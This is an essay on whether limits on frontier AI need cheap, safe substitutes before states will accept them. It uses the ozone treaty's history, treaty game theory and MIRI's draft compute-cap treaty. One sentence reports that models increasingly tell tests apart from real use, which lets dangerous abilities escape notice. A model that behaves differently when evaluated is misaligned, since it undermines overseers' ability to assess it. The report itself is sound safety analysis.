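# Do limits on frontier AI need cheap, safe alternatives before states will accept them?

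## What does it mean for a limit on AI to need a substitute?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proposals to limit it range from caps on the computing power a developer may use to bans on some kinds of research. A common objection is that no government will give up something so useful without a substitute. The objection draws on the history of arms control and environmental agreements, which also require states to give things up. One explanation for why some of these agreements worked is that states already had another way to do the job, as when other chemicals replaced the gases that harmed the ozone layer. The strength of the objection depends largely on what counts as a substitute and whether states must have one before they will accept a limit.

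### What counts as a substitute

For a treaty, a substitute is another way to get most of the benefit of a restricted thing, at a bearable cost and with less danger. It must meet all three conditions, so an alternative doesn't qualify if it is cheap and harmless but provides only a tenth of the benefit, or if it works very well but no government will pay for it.

Spray cans are an everyday example. In the 1970s many American deodorants and hair sprays used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as propellants. Scientists had argued since 1974 that these gases rise into the stratosphere and thin the ozone layer, and in 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission and two other agencies announced a plan to end non-essential uses of CFCs in aerosols. A hand pump or a different gas could deliver the same deodorant. Products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than those with them, and the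 government expected consumers to save between $58 million and $240 million a year. When the phase-out began, the Environmental Protection Agency, in *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), told shoppers that they might notice no difference, because many producers had already switched.

Even here, the answer depended on the use. The agencies exempted products such as asthma inhalers and a warning device for mines because they judged CFCs necessary in them. Treaty lawyers call this an essential-use exemption. The phrase "bearable cost" also doesn't specify who bears the cost. The same announcement included a promise of savings for consumers and an estimate that the aerosol industry could lose $169 million to $267 million a year for four years.

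Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, set substitutes beside two other kinds of technology that lower the risk from a dangerous one. The five researchers, most of them at Oxford, wanted governments to speed up the risk-reducing kinds and, where it helps, to delay the dangerous ones. As Sandbrink and colleagues define the terms, a safety technology modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm, a defensive technology lowers the risk and leaves the risky technology as it is, and a substitute technology achieves similar benefits with less risk. Sandberg, in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*, gives examples. Carbon capture on a coal plant is a safety technology, and so are the coded locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Seat belts are defensive, and clean energy is a substitute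 for fossil fuel. (The seat belt suggests that the edges blur, since it comes bolted to the car.)

The definition from Sandbrink and colleagues contains no test of price, but a government asked to give something up will certainly apply one. The 2022 scheme also separates safety technologies from substitutes on engineering grounds, which matter less when states are bargaining. Under that scheme, a safeguard that stops an AI model from giving dangerous help while leaving its other uses open is a safety technology. But for a state that is allowed the guarded model and not the unguarded one, the guarded model is the substitute. This wider sense of the word covers three candidates for AI: models built on a different design, ordinary models with safeguards, and shared or monitored computing power in place of a national build-up. It still excludes purely defensive technology. Better-patched software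 can't do what the forgone model would have done, though it may make the state less afraid of a neighbour who cheats.

### Must, may, or afterwards

"Limits need substitutes" can mean that states never accept a limit until a substitute is ready. This necessity claim is universal, so a single clear case of states accepting a limit on something they valued, with nothing to replace it, would disprove it. But it can be hard to show that states valued what they gave up. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, for example, but Sandberg attributes the success of those bans to very low demand, so a defender of the claim can fairly reply that nobody gave much up. It would be less fair for the defender to search after the fact for anything that could pass as an alternative, because such a search will usually find something. A good test would involve specifying in advance what job the restricted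 thing did, then checking whether an alternative was available when states signed, at a price they could afford.

A weaker claim is that states are more likely to accept a limit when a substitute is readily available. A single counterexample can't refute this claim. Supporting it would require comparing technologies of similar military or economic value to see whether states accepted limits more often, or sooner, where a substitute existed. Other factors could distort the comparison. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Any of these conditions could occur alongside a substitute, and the effect of one could be mistaken for the effect of the other. A list of signed treaties is also a poor sample, because it omits the limits that nobody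 managed to negotiate. Sandberg does think that speeding up safer technology is easier to sell politically than slowing or banning the dangerous kind, which is a reason to expect the weaker claim to hold but doesn't prove it.

A limit may also come before its substitute. By making the old method expensive or illegal, it gives people a reason to develop a replacement, which economists call induced innovation. Evidence for this would be a case where the substitute was missing or expensive when states signed, and later investment in it can be traced to the limit. Cases where the substitute would have been developed anyway, or where none had appeared decades after the limit began, would count against it.

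Timing is an unreliable guide to whether a limit needed a substitute, because firms can anticipate rules. According to EPA, American aerosols released 511 million pounds of fluorocarbons in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, before the ban took effect in October 1978. That decline fits two explanations. The substitute may have come first, and the government then banned what industry was already abandoning. Or producers who had heard the scientific warnings may have been cutting back because they expected a rule.

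If a limit can prompt the development of substitutes, the claim that states need a substitute before they will accept a limit is false. Its defenders could argue instead that states need only a credible prospect of a substitute. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it leads to different advice. Someone who holds the strict version should build safe alternatives now and leave diplomacy for later. On the weaker version, a treaty and a research programme could start together, and delaying the treaty might be a mistake.

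### What a limit on frontier AI could restrict

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Computers set these numbers during training by adjusting them step by step, first on a large body of data (pre-training) and then for particular tasks or behaviour (post-training). Running the finished model is called inference. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide variety of tasks.

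All of this takes computing power, or compute, which people in the field often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

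A government could aim a limit at several points in this process. The amount of compute used in training is the easiest to state and check, since it is a number and the specialised chips are costly and come from few suppliers. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a fixed cap would allow models that would take 81 times as much compute to train today. Some proposals therefore also restrict research into better training methods and chips, which is far more contentious to police.

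A limit could also cover deployment, restricting who may run a finished model and for what. Or it could name the dangerous abilities themselves, such as useful help with biological weapons. That comes closest to what people fear, and companies already do something like it voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in making such weapons. They also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

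The kind of substitute needed depends on what the limit restricts. A rule about abilities or deployment blocks some uses of an existing model, and a good safeguard might leave nearly all the others intact. Because a cap on training stops future models from being built, a substitute would have to do the work those models would have done, which is much harder to judge and harder still to supply.

Open-weight models complicate all these limits. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter them, and states cannot recall the copies by treaty.

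### A draft treaty as the test case

The agreement that Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta drafted in November 2025 is a good test case for the claims because it is unusually specific. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and its central rules concern the size of training runs.

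| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from supervised exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

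The ceiling is low, at about a five-hundredth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues chose it to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they count between 50 and 100 models that had passed it by mid-2025. To make the ceiling enforceable, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ceiling.

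An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check training runs and keep the list of approved techniques. In an emergency, its director could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a state could leave on twelve months' notice, and during that time the others might act to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

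Such a treaty would still allow plenty of AI. People could go on running existing models, including open-weight ones, and the draft encourages research on narrow applications such as drug discovery. These substitutes do well on the cost test, and on the danger test too if the treaty's drafters are right about what is dangerous. The "most of the job" test is harder to meet. Existing models may be enough for a company that uses AI to answer customers' letters, but they can't replace the scientific or military gains that a government hopes to get from the models of the 2030s. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan forgoes beneficial capabilities.

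They also don't offer a safe superintelligence in exchange for the limits. That would come later, if at all. Their suggested conditions for lifting the limits include strong controls on misuse and a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of success. They expect fear to bring governments to sign. They judged in mid-2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough, and they believe that leaders who understood the risk would act. This explanation competes with the necessity claim, although a determined defender of that claim could accommodate it by arguing that a state convinced a machine will kill everyone gives up nothing it values by not building it.

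### Who has to accept

States would want different things in exchange for accepting a limit on AI. The United States and China, the two leaders in AI, each fear falling behind the other. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Each country would therefore want proof that the other had stopped too. Such proof isn't strictly a substitute, because it can't do what the AI would have done, but it removes one strong reason for wanting the AI.

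Followers matter because, on the same estimate, a pact between the two leaders without wider enforcement would last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Most of these countries have no frontier model to lose. They want access, which the draft uses as both an incentive and a threat. Members may buy chips and run them under supervision, while requests from outsiders face a presumption of denial. For a country that was never going to train its own leading model, supervised access could pass all three tests.

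The draft would hurt some of the firms that lobby these governments more than others. Data centres could stay in private hands and earn money by running existing models. A company whose value depends on its next and larger model would get nothing comparable, and Scher and colleagues accept that industry and financial markets would bear costs. The limits on spray cans divided businesses similarly. A deodorant brand could change its propellant or fit a pump, while the five American companies that made fluorocarbons in bulk lost most of the spray-can market.

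## Why would a cheaper alternative change a state's decision?

A government considering a limit weighs what it would give up against what it would gain, and a good substitute means it gives up less. But much of a treaty's benefit comes from what other states do, and a state can often enjoy that benefit without joining, which economists call free-riding. Because no world government exists to stop this, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties and found that they achieve little when many countries share the resource.

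### Ten states and one treaty

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a simpler version that uses only arithmetic. Each state either restrains itself or doesn't. One state's restraint is worth b to every state, itself included, so when k states restrain themselves, every state gets kb. A state that restrains itself also loses c by giving up the restricted thing. The better the substitute, the smaller c is.

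Suppose a state that restrains itself loses c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of b. If c is less than b, each state gains by restraining itself whatever the others do, and states don't need a treaty. If c is more than b, no state will act alone, even though all of them might gain by acting together. Now suppose that k states join a treaty and decide jointly. Restraint gives each member kb − c, so it is worthwhile only if k is at least c/b. The stable treaty has the smallest number of members that meets this condition. If one of them leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the rest, so they give it up and the leaver loses the benefit of their restraint. In a larger treaty, a member could leave and save c while losing only b, because the others would continue to restrain themselves.

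With ten states and b = 1, the results are as follows.

| Cost of restraint (c) | Who restrains | Each restrainer gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten | Total if all ten restrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | All ten, by treaty | 0.5 | no outsiders | 5 | 5 |
| 3.5 | Four, by treaty | 0.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 0.8 | All ten, without a treaty | 9.2 | no outsiders | 92 | 92 |

When acting costs each state 9.5, all ten states join the treaty, but they gain little from it. At a cost of 3.5, the potential gains are much larger, but only four states join, and each of the six free-riders gains eight times as much as each member. At a cost of 0.8, every state acts even without a treaty.

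So a substitute that cuts the cost from 9.5 to 3.5 shrinks the treaty from ten members to four, and a further cut to 0.8 makes the treaty unnecessary. The world is better off each time, but the number of signatories doesn't reflect that. Barrett concludes more generally that a treaty can hold nearly all of the world's 200 or so countries only when the total gains from cooperating are small.

The ordinary intuition, that a cheaper alternative makes a treaty possible, does hold at the top of the range. If restraint cost 12, there would be no treaty at all, since even ten restrained states would get only 10 each. A substitute that lowered the cost to 9.5 would bring in all ten. With just two states, such as the two leaders in AI, and b still at 1, there is no pact if c is above 2, a pact of both if it is between 1 and 2, and no need for one below 1. For such a pair, a cheaper substitute can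 turn no restraint into a treaty and then a treaty into a habit, without passing through a stage where most states free-ride. (Other countries could still free-ride on the pair.)

The standard theory of repeated games allows all ten states to keep restraining themselves at a cost of 3.5 if each threatens to abandon restraint for good once any state defects. Barrett argues that this threat is not credible, because the nine remaining states would still get 5.5 each by continuing and would have every reason to overlook the defection. At a cost of 9.5 the threat is credible, because continuing would leave the nine with a net loss of 0.5 each. Even if governments reliably keep their promises, that does not help much, because no norm of international law obliges them to promise restraint.

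The number of states that join a treaty in these models depends heavily on the assumptions. *On International Cooperation*, a survey by the economist Bård Harstad (2024), works through a version in which states choose how much to cut and each further cut costs more than the last. At most three states join, however cheap or expensive cutting is. In this version, a better substitute makes the members cut more but doesn't change how many there are. Other assumptions about costs allow much larger treaties, and real treaties often have far more than three members, which economists call a paradox. I would trust these models to explain why states join or leave, but not to forecast how many will sign.

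### Penalties, payments and the fear of cheating

Real treaties can also impose a penalty t on states that stay out and give a payment s to states that join. Suppose every other state has joined and will stay in whatever this one does. By joining, this state loses c, gains b from its own restraint, avoids t and receives s, so it joins if c ≤ b + t + s.

With b = 1 and a cost of 3.5, the penalties and payments must together reach 2.5. A substitute that halves the cost to 1.75 cuts the requirement to 0.75, so the other states have to find 70% less inducement. Inducements are scarce. Harstad notes that sanctions tend to be ineffective and expensive for those who impose them, and that large cash transfers are politically difficult, which leaves market access as perhaps the main reward on offer. Barrett points out that the ozone treaty restricted trade with outsiders and the Kyoto climate treaty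 did not.

In this condition, a penalty can replace a substitute unit for unit, so a strong enough penalty would bring in a state that had no substitute. The logic of joining therefore doesn't by itself show that substitutes are necessary. Defenders of that claim also have to show that penalties and rewards large enough to replace a substitute aren't feasible. MIRI's draft treaty uses access to chips as both a reward and a penalty.

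Security rivalry adds the risk that a rival will cheat. Secretly making a banned refrigerant does a little harm to everyone, whereas secretly building a decisive weapon may do enormous harm to the rival that kept its word. If a rival would cheat undetected with probability p, and the restrained state would then lose L, the condition becomes c + pL ≤ b + t + s.

If p is 0.2 and L is 20, the expected loss is 4. Even a free substitute (c = 0) then leaves a gap of 3 for penalties and payments to fill. Better inspection could close that gap. If p fell to 0.05, the expected loss would be 1, and the state would join without any inducement. But inspection isn't enough by itself either, because with p at 0.05 and the original cost of 3.5, the gap is 3.5.

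The numbers in these extensions of Barrett's model only illustrate how the terms interact, because nobody has measured t, s, p or L for AI. L covers only the harm that a state could have avoided by building the restricted technology itself, because harm it would have suffered anyway is no reason to stay out of the agreement. A defence against the rival's weapon can therefore make joining easier by lowering L.

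### When civilian and military uses look alike

The chance of undetected cheating depends partly on the technology. Political scientists who study arms control distinguish two difficulties that are often grouped together as "dual use". The first is that outsiders may struggle to tell military uses from civilian ones. The second is that when a technology is widely used in the armed forces and the economy, inspectors sent to check one thing may learn about many others.

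Missile limits became easier to agree on once missiles could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect civilian sites as well as military ones, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and a more even balance of forces also helped.

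By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but satellites had by then become important to intelligence, navigation, targeting and commerce, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much.

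States can agree to control a technology even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, if its range of uses is narrow. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, yet most states accepted international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. One reason may be that a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

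AI has both problems. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector who could see enough to tell the difference might also see trade secrets and military plans. On this reasoning, limits on military AI have very poor prospects, and states might do better to agree on limits to how they use AI than on limits to what they possess. But other states would then discover a violation only after the harm was done.

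A cap on training applies to every large training run whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to sort civilian runs from military ones. But states lose civilian benefits along with military ones, which raises c and makes a substitute more valuable. They would still have to let inspectors into their data centres.

A substitute can make cheating harder to spot. If a permitted AI system runs on the same chips as a forbidden one and looks much like it from outside, a state could run the forbidden system and claim it was the permitted one. Suppose the substitute cuts c from 3.5 to 1 but raises p from 0.2 to 0.35. The total cost of joining then rises from 7.5 to 8, with L still at 20, so the cheaper alternative makes agreement harder.

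### Keeping the agreement

A state that has joined an agreement must repeatedly decide whether to comply. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, model countries that invest in technology in each period and then choose whether to emit more or less pollution. In their model, a country that cheats gains an extra benefit for one period, then the others notice and everyone goes back to polluting.

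Whether a country gains more from cheating or complying depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next period compared with this one. It complies if its gain from cooperation in each period is at least (1 − δ)/δ times its one-off gain from cheating. At δ = 0.8, the gain from cooperation must be at least a quarter of the gain from cheating, and at δ = 0.5 it must be at least as large. Complying therefore requires a larger gain than joining, which requires only that the gain from cooperation be positive.

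A country's technology affects how tempted it is to break a climate agreement. Clean technology, such as wind power, reduces what a country gains by emitting more, while "brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, increases it. When countries are too impatient to keep an ideal agreement, Harstad and colleagues find that the best agreement they can keep requires them to invest more in clean technology than would otherwise be efficient, and less in brown. The clean technology only has to make cheating worth less to a country than continued cooperation, even if the country would still pollute without an agreement.

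They also find that the most reluctant countries should invest the most in clean technology, because they are the most tempted to break the agreement. Diplomats usually do the opposite and offer reluctant countries easier terms, which may persuade them to sign but leave them poorly equipped to comply.

A large stock of chips suited to training frontier models is probably the closest AI equivalent to drilling equipment. A state that already owns the chips can break a limit quickly and profit from doing so. It would profit less if a safer system already did most of the work a frontier model would do.

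Better defences could make a state either more or less willing to limit AI. Harstad and colleagues conclude that countries should also hold back on adaptation to climate change, such as sturdier infrastructure, because a country that suffers less from pollution has less to fear if the agreement collapses. In the joining condition above, a good defence had the opposite effect because it lowered the loss from a rival's cheating. A state that mainly fears its rival may therefore find an AI limit easier to accept once it has good defences. But if it mainly fears an accident with powerful AI anywhere, including at home, better defences could weaken its reason for keeping the limit.

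The result depends on a threat that everyone will go back to polluting, the kind of threat Barrett doubts. Harstad adds that a country with plenty of clean energy has little reason to burn more fuel, even to punish a violator, so good substitutes can weaken the punishment as well as the temptation to cheat. Where clean investment is cheap and produces most of the emissions cuts, the best agreement countries can keep may require them to invest less than they would like. His survey also shows that a better chance of detecting cheating allows deeper cuts.

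### Why a state might delay its own substitute

If substitutes make agreements easier to join and keep, governments that want an agreement seem to have good reason to develop them early, but doing so can weaken their position in the talks. A government that already has a substitute loses little by restraining itself, so the others will ask it to do more. One without a substitute can say that restraint would be ruinous and ask for a lighter share. Economists call this the hold-up problem. Those who invested least hold up the talks until they get better terms, and a government that foresees this invests less. Harstad cites a 2008 *New York Times* report in which countries seeking concessions on climate complained that nations like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

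Suppose a substitute costs 4 to develop and would save its developer 6 under a future treaty. If the other states then demand extra restraint that uses up half of the saving, the developer keeps 3 and is 1 worse off than if it had done nothing. Expecting a treaty also discourages development because a government that thinks the talks will largely solve the problem has less reason to prepare for their failure.

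In Harstad's model, these pressures can push investment below what it would have been if no talks were expected. Everyone can end up worse off than if they had never negotiated, especially when agreements are short and the next round of bargaining is always near. The remedy is to settle the limits first, and for long enough that states have time to invest afterwards. A state that already knows its limit keeps the full benefit of finding a cheaper way to meet it, and a tighter limit gives it more reason to look. But uncertainty is a reason for shorter agreements, because nobody knows what the right limit will be decades from now.

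This complicates the advice to build safe alternatives first and leave diplomacy for later. A government that expected talks on AI could improve its bargaining position by having no safer system ready, or by exaggerating what one would cost. But the effect may be weaker for AI than for wind farms. Companies might develop a safer system because customers will pay for it, whatever their government expects from a treaty. A government also can't easily hide a product that is on sale.

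Costs can also change after states sign. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, argues that modest early cuts can lead firms to find cheaper methods, which then make stricter targets achievable. Dugoua bases this argument on patents and scientific articles from the years around the ozone treaty. In the ten-state example, a treaty that everyone joined at a cost of 9.5 could eventually lower the cost below 1, and the states would then no longer need the treaty.

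## Did the ozone treaty wait for cheap substitutes?

When the Montreal Protocol was agreed in 1987, substitutes for CFCs were readily available for spray cans, but the leading alternatives for refrigerators and car air conditioners were chemicals that no company had yet produced commercially. The protocol committed industrialised countries to halve their production and use of CFCs by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a ban. It is the usual example of an agreement that worked because states had substitutes. In 2002 *The New York Times* attributed its success largely to substitutes that were "readily available", a claim that Dugoua quotes in order to test it.

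### From the warning to the ban

Researchers at General Motors identified CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. Earlier refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so manufacturers later used them to blow foam, clean circuit boards and propel sprays. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs thin the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light.

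The American aerosol ban of 1978 covered only "nonessential" uses. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) recounts that these were the uses that had substitutes, and that regulators left the rest for later. The ban therefore waited for cheap substitutes by design. Most European governments still refused to follow, even though European firms were selling CFC-free sprays in the United States. In 1987, cosmetic and convenience sprays still made up more than a third of the world's use of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each chemical does (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

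CFCs were harder to replace in their other uses. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, DuPont, the American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. In a statement to Grist, an environmental news site, Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the treaty, said DuPont reported in 1979 that alternatives were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. In October 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze CFC production. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and his first head of the agency had little interest in the idea. By about 1981 DuPont and the other producers had stopped their research, since few customers would pay more for a substitute while CFCs remained legal and cheap.

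The threat of regulation came back in 1986, a year after British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". At an EPA workshop that year, DuPont repeated its 1979 findings on alternatives, having done no research in between. Parson says most people had taken the 1979 report to mean that success was unlikely. This time, with some encouragement from environmental groups and EPA officials, they concluded that several more years of work and a higher price would probably make some alternatives usable. By September, the American industry had accepted the idea of a mild international limit, and DuPont was reviving its research.

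In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. American CFC producers had been prepared to accept something like a freeze, and they protested at the treaty's 50% cut. In March 1988 NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for most CFCs to 1996.

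### What people could use instead in 1987

How ready the substitutes were depended on the job, as the accounts by Falkner and Andersen and colleagues show.

| Use of CFCs | Alternatives in September 1987 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Cheap and proven: other propellants, pumps, roll-ons | By the end of the 1980s most of Europe was on course for a 90% cut |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22, a related chemical already in large-scale production | US regulators approved it for this use in 1988, and companies agreed to drop CFCs within a year |
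| Cleaning electronics | None that the industry accepted | World use of the main solvent, CFC-113, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | Promising candidates such as HFC-134a, not yet in commercial production | Use of ozone-depleting chemicals kept rising until 1990, and US car makers planned to start switching in 1994 |

The Protocol capped each country's total without specifying which uses to cut, so a government could start wherever replacement was cheapest. Worldwide, switching propellants alone could have achieved about two-thirds of a 50% cut. Better containment and recycling offered further cheap reductions. The United States had already made the easy cuts in spray cans, so it had to cut uses that were harder to replace. Dugoua suggests that even there, the first reductions looked cheap in 1987, and only a complete phase-out looked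 expensive and uncertain.

A regulator who waited for chemical producers to declare a substitute ready might have waited a long time. Electronics firms had called CFC-113 essential, and chemical companies warned that it would be harder to replace than the other common CFCs. But AT&T then helped to develop a cleaner derived from natural materials, and other firms changed their soldering so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. Electronics firms found these alternatives while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement. DuPont's forecast also proved too pessimistic. It had said substitutes would take ten years, but three years after reviving its research it was promising commercial HFC-134a by the end of 1990.

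Estimates of the substitutes' price varied. A group of experts whom the EPA convened in 1987 expected them to cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives a projection of five to ten times. On the EPA group's figures, the extra cost was $2.60 to $7 per kilogram, a small part of the price of a refrigerator. New compressors and other equipment were a larger expense, which Maxwell and Briscoe judged manageable if companies could spread it over time.

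A limit can also make a substitute competitive after states sign, by raising the price of the product it replaces. Dugoua cites a 1983 estimate that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. If that was right, a chemical costing five times the old CFC price would have become cheaper than CFCs without any technical progress.

Owners of old equipment had a different problem, because a substitute that works in new cars may be little help to people who already own a car. In 1993, American car makers pointed out that 140 million cars still relied on CFCs for air conditioning. DuPont planned to stop making them the following year, but the US government asked the company to continue for another year.

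### Counting patents and papers

Dugoua's study was the first to measure whether the treaty had led to more research on substitutes. It tracks 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs in foams, cooling and cleaning. Dugoua searched US patents and the ScienceDirect database of scientific articles for every known English name of each molecule, and found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. Twelve of the molecules come from a December 1988 report, so the list may favour chemicals that firms were already pursuing by then. But chemists had long known that replacements would come from close relatives of CFCs, because these were most likely to behave like CFCs.

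Research on these molecules might have grown after 1987 just because chemical research was growing overall. To check, Dugoua compared them with hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which have a similar range of industrial uses but are unrelated to the ozone layer. The comparison group was the 28 pollutants whose counts had followed the trend most similar to the substitutes' before 1987. The estimated effect is the rise for the substitutes minus the rise for this group.

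Each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Each also gained about 13 extra articles a year between 1988 and 1995, an increase of more than 500%.

About 40% of the patents mention more than one of the molecules, and this method counts those patents once for each molecule they mention. Dugoua therefore ran a second test that treats all 14 molecules as a single substance and counts each document once. It compares them with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other chemicals chosen to match the substitutes' record up to 1985. This test gives smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. These figures are safer to cite, and they still show that research more than doubled.

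Firms could have made their breakthrough earlier and kept it secret until a treaty created a market. Dugoua reasons that the signing would then have set off a rush of patent applications, because any firm that delayed risked losing its invention to a rival. The monthly figures show no such rush. Patenting climbed gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily, so both probably had a head start on some of the technology.

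Dugoua also considered whether worried consumers had driven the research. Six of the molecules were for uses that shoppers never see, such as large industrial chillers, and patents for almost all of these molecules also rose sharply.

It is harder to credit the results to the signing alone, because the estimates cover everything that happened in those years, including national laws, the amendments of 1990 and 1992, and the Ozone Trends Panel's findings. Those findings came only six months after the signing and may have convinced firms that much tougher rules were on the way. Patents are also an imperfect measure. DuPont spent $70 million on research in the 1970s, close to the $75 million or more it committed in 1988 and 1989 even before allowing for inflation, yet the earlier research barely shows up in the patent counts. Andersen and colleagues also report that by 2017 only about 15% of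 the former uses of ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to fluorinated chemicals, the family to which all 14 molecules belong. For the rest, people had switched to other technologies, contained the chemicals better, or done without. The study therefore measures work on the uses that were hard to replace in those ways, and misses much of how ozone-depleting chemicals were phased out.

Dugoua published the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025, with the same conclusion that the treaty increased research on alternatives.

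### A candidate or a product

Parson and the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. argued about this history in 2011, after a report on climate politics repeated the claim that alternatives to CFCs were available when governments acted. Parson called the claim simply wrong. In the statement to Grist, he agreed that within a few years of 1974 chemists had a couple of dozen plausible replacements and possible ways to make them, but nobody had shown that any would work in a major use. He said the advances that showed replacements would work began in early 1988 and continued for years, each for a particular chemical in a particular application. Firms pursued these advances because they expected regulation.

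Pielke thought this was greatly overstated. In *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011), he pointed out that DuPont had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the Montreal signing. He argued that small technical advances made small regulatory steps easier, which encouraged further advances, and that this process had started well before 1987. In *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (2012), he wrote more bluntly that innovation had come before the treaty.

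Much of the disagreement disappears once candidate chemicals are distinguished from working products. A process patent protects one way of making a chemical, but it doesn't show that a factory can make the chemical at a tolerable price, that it is safe to breathe, or that a compressor will run on it for ten years. Dugoua found about one patent a year that mentioned HFC-134a before 1987, and about 30 a year from 1987 to 1990. In 1988 the trade press still expected no commercial production before 1993. Parson is right that no cheap, working product existed when states signed, at least for the uses that mattered most for a full ban.

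Pielke has the stronger argument on why governments thought the cuts were feasible. Because they knew of a candidate substitute, they could see the problem as one of engineering, with a cost and a timetable. The blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011) includes an email from a former lobbyist for the car-parts trade, who recalled that the industry knew in 1987 of substitutes that would cost more and probably perform slightly worse, and already had a dollar figure for the expense. An anonymous recollection after 24 years is weak evidence, and it concerns the US Senate's vote on the treaty, which came after the signing. But it is consistent with the EPA group's estimate and DuPont's 1986 presentation.

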